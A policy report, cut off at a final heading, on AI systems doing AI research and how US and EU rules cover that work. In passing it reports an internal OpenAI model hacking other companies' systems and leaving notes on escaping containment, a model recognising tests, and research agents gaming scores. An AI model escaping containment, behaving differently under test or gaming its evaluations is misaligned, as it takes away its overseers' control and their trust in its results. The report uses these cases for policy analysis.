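# Regulating the use of AI to build AI: rules for the development process and the limits of capability-based rules

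## How AI is used to build AI, and what current rules measure

AI-assisted development is any use of AI systems in the research, coding, data work, training or testing that produces other AI systems. At the leading companies in late 2026, AI systems write most of the code, run many of the experiments, and generate and grade some of the data used to train new models. Most laws on advanced AI focus instead on how much computation went into a model, what the model can do in tests, or when its developer releases it to the public.

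### The development cycle

Work on a new model begins with ideas about what to change, such as the layout of the neural network, the mix of data, or the way training rewards a good answer. Researchers test these ideas on small models, drop most of the ideas, and try the rest at larger scale. They repeat these early steps many times before a company commits its chips to a large training run. The research group Epoch AI made a first attempt to list all the tasks involved in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which has more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

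AI systems do less of the deciding than of any other part of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's own agents by Epoch's phases and reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. (An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It executes code, reads the result and carries on until it finishes the task or gives up.) People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

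Coding is much further along. Engineers describe what they want, and agents write the code, run it and correct it. According to *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, the company's model Claude also reads every proposed change to its codebase before it goes in. Anthropic tested Claude on the bugs behind past incidents on its public service and found that this review would have caught roughly a third of them.

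Developers prepare training data by collecting and filtering text, code and images, and they increasingly have models write some of the material, which researchers call synthetic data. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 recent papers and found 340 on models that learn from data, rewards or corrections they produced themselves. The method works when a program can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, but the results degrade when nothing can check them. Distillation is a related method that trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers use it to put much of a large model's skill into a cheaper one, and a competitor can attempt it with answers collected from a public service.

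Pretraining is a long run on thousands of chips in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments. Agents now watch these runs for faults, and OpenAI puts their success rate at 79 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents also repair the infrastructure around training. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster, and Claude isolated the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours. The work would normally have taken two or three days.

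A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it useful, partly through worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Another AI system may write the tasks, build the practice environment or give the scores. Chen and colleagues regard the scoring as the weak point of every such training loop, because a model that learns from an unreliable judge learns to exploit the judge. Testing often depends on AI scoring too, with a second model marking the answers when developers measure what a model can do and how it behaves.

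Developers usually give a model that has reached this stage to their own staff first. Internal use means use inside the company, before release or without it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes released models that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The length of internal use before a model is launched or announced varies a good deal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, while Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The last stage is release, when the developer may sell access to everyone, give access to a few chosen partners (as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview) or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download.

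### Tools, whole tasks and a closed loop

People use the phrase "AI building AI" for at least three situations, and a rule written for one of them can miss the others.

Epoch AI rates the use of AI in each research task on a scale from 0 to 5. An engineer who asks a chatbot for a function and pastes it into a file is at about a 2: the AI system speeds up parts of the work while a person directs and reviews everything. At 4, the system completes most of a task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves. At 5, it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch's own judgement, which it calls "quite subjective". Automated AI research, meaning AI-assisted development in which AI systems do whole tasks or projects with little human direction, is at the top of this scale. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated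 research intern", which falls somewhat lower. The intern can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make still better ones. Using AI as a tool or an intern does not by itself create this loop, because the models it helps build must in turn be better at building models. No single program has to rewrite itself, and people may stay involved throughout. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". A rule that used Anthropic's definition would cover no existing system, while one that used the broader definition would cover work that companies are doing now.

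Chen and colleagues classify improvement loops by how much people check the changes. In the first group, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal approves changes while people audit the outcomes. The third group is closed loops, which have no human review. Nearly everything in their survey belongs to the second group. They also distinguish improvement against a fixed outside standard, such as a test suite, from open-ended improvement, in which the system changes the standard as well. Open-ended improvement worries them more because there is no fixed standard to measure it against.

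Even a loop that AI systems mostly run may not speed up much. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why. If AI systems do a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest goes at its old pace, then the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

A company can automate most of its tasks and still see only a modest change in the pace of progress until the remaining tasks speed up too. If nine-tenths of the work runs ten times as fast, the whole runs a little over five times as fast. Even if that nine-tenths took no time at all, the whole would run only ten times as fast. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code. Computing power for experiments is another limit, and faster coding doesn't relieve it.

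### From Good's argument to Anthropic's figures

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge kept this proviso when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good's argument includes no reason why each improvement should be as large as the one before. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, progress will slow down instead of accelerating.

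For decades, self-improving AI remained theoretical. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Chen and colleagues point to two more recent systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which instead use language models to search for better algorithms. Some of those algorithms are used in the infrastructure for developing AI. Parts of the self-improvement loop have thus arrived before a machine that surpasses people at everything.

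*When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic has come to use AI in its own development work in stages. Until 2023, people wrote the code. Chatbots then supplied snippets, coding agents began editing whole files in 2025, and the agents of 2026 run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, which the company dates "20XX" and labels "closing the loop", agents would build and train models themselves.

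The most repeated figure is that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

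Anthropic's experiments are more informative about research itself. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude must make a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the 52-fold result doesn't show how much real training would speed up. The test is more useful for comparing the models with each other and with a skilled person.

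In another experiment, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

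Anthropic sees the largest remaining gap in judgement about what to try next. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken an unproductive turn, showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, acting as judge and able to see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. However, the human had room to do better in all of these moments. In 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

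Outside measurements show a similar trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length was doubling about every seven months. Anthropic says it has doubled about every four months more recently, with Claude models going from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to twelve-hour tasks two years later.

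Anthropic draws three possible futures from this: progress stalls, development becomes largely automated while people still set its direction, or AI systems begin to build their successors. It thinks the evidence points towards the second and does not rule out the third. Most of the figures come from the company's own records, and Claude judged some of them. Chen and colleagues use the essay for its framing but not as evidence. That seems too strict for the code share, which is a count, but about right for the estimates of how much faster research goes.

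### What current rules measure

Whether a rule for advanced AI applies usually depends on one of three things: the amount of computation used to train the model, the model's results on capability tests, or its release.

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) multiplied by the number of text fragments the model trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion fragments therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. California's law SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Compute thresholds are practical for lawmakers because a developer can calculate the number before training starts, and a cutoff this high excludes universities and small firms.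 Compute also serves as a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure, because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Epoch AI calls such inputs "only rough proxies" for capability.

Testing measures a model's capabilities directly. As METR notes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, many frontier developers have committed to basing a model's safeguards on its measured capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a case from September 2026, when the company concluded that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. This met the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's own framework and triggered stronger safeguards. Such a threshold is easy to defend because it puts the burden on models that can do serious harm, whatever their size. A capability-based rule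 applies once a model can do certain things, or once a proxy such as training compute suggests that it can.

Applying rules at release is an approach taken from ordinary product law, under which a car or a drug must meet its requirements before it reaches buyers. Release exposes the public to the risk, and it gives an authority a definite product and date to work with while leaving research fairly free. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI rules inherited two assumptions with this approach, namely that development ends before deployment begins and that the danger lies in use by outsiders. Both assumptions hold less well when AI is used to build AI. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question whether the EU's act covers a model that its maker uses only in-house, although newer laws in California and New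 York require large developers to say how they manage the risks of internal use.

A process rule would apply to how AI is developed, including how AI systems are used in that process, whatever the finished model can do. A model's size, test scores and release date do not record this process. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. A high score shows that a model could do the work, but not how much of it the developer has handed over or whether people can still follow it.

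Timing is also a problem, because a model can help build its successors before it is released. Anthropic polled its researchers about their work with Mythos Preview in March 2026, after staff had gained access to the model and before the public had heard of it. Anything that work contributed to later models came before release. Tests can happen earlier, but they require a working model, and staff may already be using it to write code or grade answers. A compute threshold can miss this kind of work too, because a model below the threshold can still produce data for a much larger one. Delaney and colleagues write that a model, or a person misusing it, could corrupt the next generation through synthetic data, practice environments, evaluations, training code and the AI systems that do the grading. Such damage could compound over time and be hard to detect. If a model can shape its successor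 before its size, test results or release brings it under any rule, lawmakers need to decide when the law should apply.

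## Deciding whether AI-assisted development needs rules of its own

A rule on AI-assisted development is worthwhile only if it prevents harm that a rule on finished models, such as a required test before release, would not. Supporters of regulating development worry about four harms that rules on finished models might not prevent: faster progress could leave too little time to prepare defences, people could lose track of what their AI systems are doing, one model could pass its flaws to the next, and a company could hold models far more powerful than the public knows about.

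### What a rule on finished models would miss

New AI capabilities can help attackers before anyone has a defence ready. Patching software or developing a countermeasure to a virus takes time, and if AI speeds up AI research, there will be less time between one dangerous capability and the next. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose release brought a sharp jump in what AI models could do in cybersecurity. In the report's most worrying scenarios, jumps of that size could come every week or even every day.

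A rule on finished models deals with part of this. It can delay a model's public release while defenders use the model to find and fix security flaws, which is the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the US government's 30-day early access programme. This approach suits software better than biology, where defenders can do much less in advance. It also depends on how quickly developers produce stronger models. If they finished one every week, four more would be waiting by the time a 30-day head start ended. Regulators could keep delaying the release of them all, but then the most powerful models would accumulate inside the companies.

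Automated research could also produce more than people can check. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that ten thousand AI agents, each writing a thousand tokens (fragments of text) per second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could cover about a hundred million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. The estimate assumes that the agents are rarely idle and have enough chips for their experiments. The true figure could be much lower and still be far more than anyone could read.

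The head of a human laboratory doesn't read everything either, so volume alone overstates the problem, but that person has colleagues who would notice something odd and speak up. People overseeing AI researchers would have to rely on summaries and alarms from other AI systems, and Lermen notes that people stop double-checking an automated process once its first few results turn out fine. Testing the finished model does little about this, because a model can pass every test without anyone at the company understanding why its AI researchers built it the way they did. Testing at release also comes too late to prevent damage that agents do during development. Fist and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's controls failed to stop a model in internal use from reaching the open internet and hacking into other companies' systems.

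Delaney and colleagues warned that a flaw in one model can reach the next through the data, code and tests that the earlier model produces. In the worst case, a model would pass on aims of its own. Fist and colleagues mention a report that an OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity test, left notes for future models on how to escape the company's containment. The contents of the notes are still unclear, and leaving notes is very different from shaping a successor's training.

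Testing the successor would catch an inherited flaw that shows up in its behaviour, but testing is less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity found signs that it recognised the test in 29 percent. When Anthropic suppressed this internal signal, misbehaviour rose modestly. The results would be even less reliable if an AI system with the same flaw wrote the tests or graded the answers. A process rule could require developers to record which models generated the training data and which graded the answers, so that investigators could trace a flaw and find other models that share it. These records alone would not reveal a hidden aim.

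Companies may also end up with models far more capable than any the public has seen. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that companies often use new models to advance their AI research before releasing them. If those models speed up the research, the gap between internal and public models widens. Fist and colleagues fear that a company in this position could gain great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. They call the risk speculative but cite historical precedents, including tobacco companies that knew more than the public about the effects of smoking and used their money and influence to deceive people.

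A release rule can't close this gap and may widen it, since a stricter test at release gives companies another reason to keep a model in-house. A process rule is one remedy, but a law could instead require companies to tell the government about any powerful model they use internally, whether or not staff use it for AI research. Lost oversight and inherited flaws are stronger grounds for a process rule, and they can do damage however fast AI research moves. Shorter warning times and secret capabilities matter far more if AI is speeding up that research.

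### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI was improving quickly before AI systems did much of the development work, so fast progress alone doesn't show that they are speeding it up. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) combine three long-running trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better methods get about 3 times as much out of the same computing. Multiplied together, these trends increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) about 11 times a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Evidence of acceleration would have to show progress faster than trends like these.

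There is good evidence that AI systems can do a growing share of AI research. Fist and colleagues reviewed this evidence in August 2026, drawing on METR's measurements of task length and Anthropic's experiments with its own models. They also cite a simple METR forecast in which AI systems take over more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

The evidence that this has made AI improve faster overall is much weaker. Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. Both could be right, because one company can jump ahead without changing the trend across the industry.

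METR (2026) instead examined the public record of improvements to algorithms, and in August found no appreciable acceleration. METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle". In January, researchers had reported advancing the state of the art on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing. AI companies had also announced many efficiency gains found with their own AI tools. One possible explanation is that companies keep their most valuable improvements secret, so the public record misses them.

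Even some forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion thought AI's effect on the pace of AI research was still small in early 2026. One of them, from the AI Futures Project, put the overall speed-up at less than 50 percent in a comment on policy writer Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold gain in March, but that was for their own output, not the pace of research as a whole.

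The newest evidence is a late November 2026 *Financial Times* interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems now help the lab's researchers design models, generate training data and debug successors, although Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

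A leading developer credits AI with its recent progress, which matters even if the developer has an interest in the claim. The release schedule is weaker evidence. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they are closer to versions of one generation than to successive generations.

More data may not settle the matter. CSET found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress will speed up or level off, and it notes that the two sides have different assumptions about how AI research works. They could interpret the same data differently. Chan and colleagues point out that existing data also don't show whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. Lermen expects capabilities work to speed up more. A program can score code or mathematics, but researchers have no agreed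 way to score a model's honesty or its willingness to accept correction.

### Gains that feed on themselves

A single speed-up is much less alarming than one that keeps producing further speed-ups. Suppose that AI systems contribute one unit of improvement to the next generation of models, and that each unit leads to 0.8 units in the following cycle. The gains are then 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and their total approaches a limit of 5. If each unit instead leads to 1.2 units, the gains grow every cycle, and their total reaches about 26 after ten cycles and about 187 after twenty.

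Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a mathematical model around a ratio of this kind:

R = χ*a* / σ.

Here *a* is how much a small increase in AI research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The term χ is the share of that gain, between 0 and 1, that makes it through review, testing and training into the next models. The last term, σ, is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. A small gain grows over successive development cycles when R is above one and fades when R is below one.

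The ratio R can change even if *a* stays the same. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *a* stays at 3. At the start, half of the gain gets through and σ is 2, so R is 0.75. As AI systems improve, more of the gain gets through, and R rises to about 1.06. Then the remaining problems become so hard that R falls below one again. The loop stops amplifying itself, but the progress made in the meantime remains.

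Several things could keep the ratio below one. Research problems may get harder faster than AI systems get better at solving them. Scarce computing power can leave good ideas untested, so less of the potential gain reaches the next model. Slow experiments and human review can have the same effect if they create a backlog.

But if experiments and review only lengthen each cycle, the ratio stays the same and growth takes longer. With a ratio of 1.2, Burtsev's equations limit the growth of a small advantage to 44 percent a year if a cycle takes six months, and to 20 percent if it takes a year. Fist and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data might also be an obstacle, and that skills learned in mathematics and coding might not carry over to messier work. Genewein and colleagues note that obstacles normally slow such growth eventually, but that nobody knows when they will do so for AI research.

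Some of Burtsev's results make it harder to draft a rule. A loop whose ratio has just passed one looks much like ordinary progress, because the extra growth is slow at first. A well-funded company can also progress very fast with a ratio well below one. Studying one company at a time can miss a ratio above one that arises between companies. If each unit of improvement at either of two labs leads to 0.7 further units inside that lab and 0.4 at the other, neither lab passes one by itself, but together they have a ratio of 1.1.

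Feedback can make a large difference even when the ratio is below one. In Burtsev's baseline, which has no feedback from AI to AI research, AI reaches broad competence after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Weak feedback, with a ratio that never passes one, brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. The strongest feedback Burtsev tries shortens the time between the two levels from 72 years to less than half a year. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate different patterns, not to make forecasts, and there are no direct estimates of the ratio for real AI development.

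One experiment comes close to testing the ratio on a small scale. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, put an AI research agent through eight days of repeated rewrites to its own code. The rewrites changed how the agent searched for solutions and managed its memory, but not its underlying language models. The system kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The agent's score on hidden tests rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that people had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

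The ratio depends on whether the improved agent was also better at making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues had one of the improved agents do the rewriting. It kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it did the job better than the human-built agent.

### Whether to act before the evidence is in

A process rule would affect much useful work. The same agents and chips that could drive a self-improvement loop also fix bugs, test safeguards and build defensive tools. Fist and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, warn that slowing frontier AI development could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. Automated research can also reduce some of the problems that worry its critics. When Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on a separate set of tasks, the rate of score gaming fell from 55 to 32 percent over the run, although nobody had selected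 for this reduction.

Dean Ball objects that governments would write bad rules. In Hyperdimensional, he accepts that automated AI research has begun and could matter enormously. In his cautious scenario, noticeably better models arrive every month or two, and in his most dramatic one, superintelligence arrives within a couple of years at most. He still opposes mandatory standards for now, because he doubts that officials could design good ones and expects advanced AI to change both what standards can achieve and what they should require. He thinks a premature attempt would probably make safety practices worse.

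Ball would rather have private bodies, under federal oversight, check whether AI companies do what they have publicly promised, much as auditors check company accounts. In his example, within a day of OpenAI releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex, an advocacy group accused the company of breaking California's SB 53, and no trusted body existed to settle the dispute. Ball admits that the checkers could grow too close to the industry or turn the work into box-ticking. Auditors who hold a company to its own promises would also have no grounds to object to its automated research if the company had promised nothing about it.

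In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects of more capable AI will spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. Their newsletter of the same name applies a similar argument to AI research. It reports that frontier agents did poorly on open-ended research. If agents can't speed up that part of the work, then by Amdahl's law even a hundredfold speed-up in the rest would do little for overall progress.

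That bottleneck may not last. The newsletter leaves open whether self-improvement depends on open-ended research, and Fist and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that show rapid gains on open-ended tasks over eight months. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend making society more resilient to harm from AI. Resilience helps against an attack even when no rule covered the model that made it possible, but it does much less about lost oversight or inherited flaws inside a company.

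In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and colleagues summarise its claims as follows: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and an option to slow down is a good way to address them.

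The signatories have inside knowledge of the work, which gives their warning some weight, but the letter gives no specific evidence for its claims. Fist and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards automation and mostly qualitative arguments for the rest. The signatories ask for the ability to slow AI research, which is easier to defend than an immediate slowdown.

CSET says an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, which is a reason not to wait for proof before making rules. A government that waited for clear signs that AI research was accelerating might have only months to pass a law and hire people who could enforce it. Fist and colleagues add that if serious harm came before any rules existed, public pressure could produce a crude law, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres, that would block useful AI along with the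 dangerous kind. But the same uncertainty makes a limit hard to apply, because officials who cannot tell whether AI research is about to speed up sharply also cannot tell when the limit should begin.

This favours rules that would be worth having even if AI research never accelerates, which is one of the criteria Fist and colleagues use to choose their recommendations. A duty to supervise research agents would meet this criterion, as would a duty to record which models helped build a successor, provided that the paperwork stays light. Both duties address harms that do not depend on the speed of research. A limit on that speed is harder to justify on present evidence. Fist and colleagues would prepare for one now and use it only if automated research crossed a defined danger threshold, while Ball would hold off on all mandatory standards. They disagree mainly about whether officials could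 set such a threshold well.

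## Checking what existing laws already cover

No law in force specifically regulates the use of AI to build AI. Several rules cover part of it, mostly through duties about internal use. California has binding duties for large developers, and New York will have them from January 2027. The EU's duties are binding too, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply before release. The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

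| Rule | What triggers it | Does it reach internal use? | Does it mention AI-assisted development? | What must the developer do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; most duties also need over $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes | No | Publish and follow a risk framework; send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
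| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same | Yes | No | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | Disputed before release | No | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer signs it | Partly | Yes | Assess whether a model can automate AI research; report its use in developing other models |
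| Executive Order 14409 | A model's result on a classified cybersecurity test | Not by its own terms | No | Nothing; the developer may offer the government early access |
| White House Accord | The developer signs it | Partly, through controls during training | Not in its reported terms | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, with no legal penalty for failing to |

### California and New York

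The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains, it followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was later amended to match much of SB 53 and will take effect in that form.

Both laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The duties on internal use apply only to a "large" frontier developer, whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

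The RAISE Act requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer handles catastrophic risks from using its models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The act does not define "extensively", which leaves developers room to decide when early use by a few teams has become extensive.

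The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California the summary goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The summaries are confidential, although New York's office may share them with other government bodies.

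How much of this applies to AI-assisted development depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Faster AI progress is not on the list. A company that expected its research agents to escape its control and do damage on that scale would have to plan for it, but one whose agents wrote training code that nobody could follow might reasonably conclude that no such incident was foreseeable and so have little to report. Neither law requires a company to say how much of its research it has automated.

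These laws do turn a company's own promises into legal duties. If a company's framework limits automated research, breaking those limits can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But a company can leave automated research out of its framework. It can also change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

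The quarterly summaries have a similar weakness. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that if a company only has to report on the assessments it carries out, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, it has a reason to assess less, or less rigorously. A legislature could fix this by specifying what the assessments must contain, including the part models play in training their successors.

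New York may already have another way to ask companies about AI-assisted development. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The act lists ownership, addresses and contacts as the contents, but also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". The office could try to add the questions on that basis. Companies could argue that the legislature meant only the kind of information listed.

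### Voluntary federal arrangements

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order directs officials to create a classified test of what models can do in cybersecurity, and it leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

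The order also covers unfinished models, since a developer can ask for a decision on a model that is still under development. However, a model that was excellent at designing its successors but mediocre at hacking would not meet the test. The order also states that the section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and this applies to development as well as release, so an agency that wanted to license automated research would need another legal basis.

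The details are in a framework that leading companies accepted at a White House meeting in August. The government did not publish it, and in September advocacy organisations asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Public knowledge of the framework comes from press reports. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that it covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks, although a person familiar with the meeting said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risks". Officials reportedly want models that are close to launch, by which time staff may have been using them for months.

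Under one reported term, a company's employees would have limited access to a model while the government reviews it. That would interrupt the model's use in AI-assisted development for up to a month, but only if the company had chosen to submit it.

Critics doubt that companies have much choice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that, after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The think tank concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, and the sequence supports that view, since any company could see what had happened to Anthropic. But the pressure has been about who outside the company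 may use a model, and has largely not affected the developer's own use of it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, goes further into the development process but has no legal force. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the two-page text. They agreed to monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training as well as deployment, and to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor are to check that these controls work and report to an independent committee of each company's board.

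Such controls could catch a research agent that tampered with a training run. The accord does not require anyone to tell the government, though. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The text allows for turning the measures into law later. To do that, legislators would have to define "frontier model" and decide who outside the company sees the auditor's findings.

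### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of these rules, a tenth of the American figure. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under Article 55, the developer must then test the model, secure it and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model.

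The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). For companies the size of OpenAI and Anthropic, that is far more than the penalties in California or New York.

The Act does not mention AI-assisted development, but its Code of Practice for general-purpose models does. The Code is voluntary. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. It lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities that signatories should consider when looking for systemic risks. Signatories also agree to give the AI Office a report on each model that describes how it has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

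That item in the report is the closest any of these rules comes to a process rule. But the report is due around the time of release, so it can describe months of internal use that have already happened. The Code also doesn't specify how to measure how much work the model did, so a signatory could meet the requirement with a paragraph in general terms.

### Who had to hear about the Hugging Face breach

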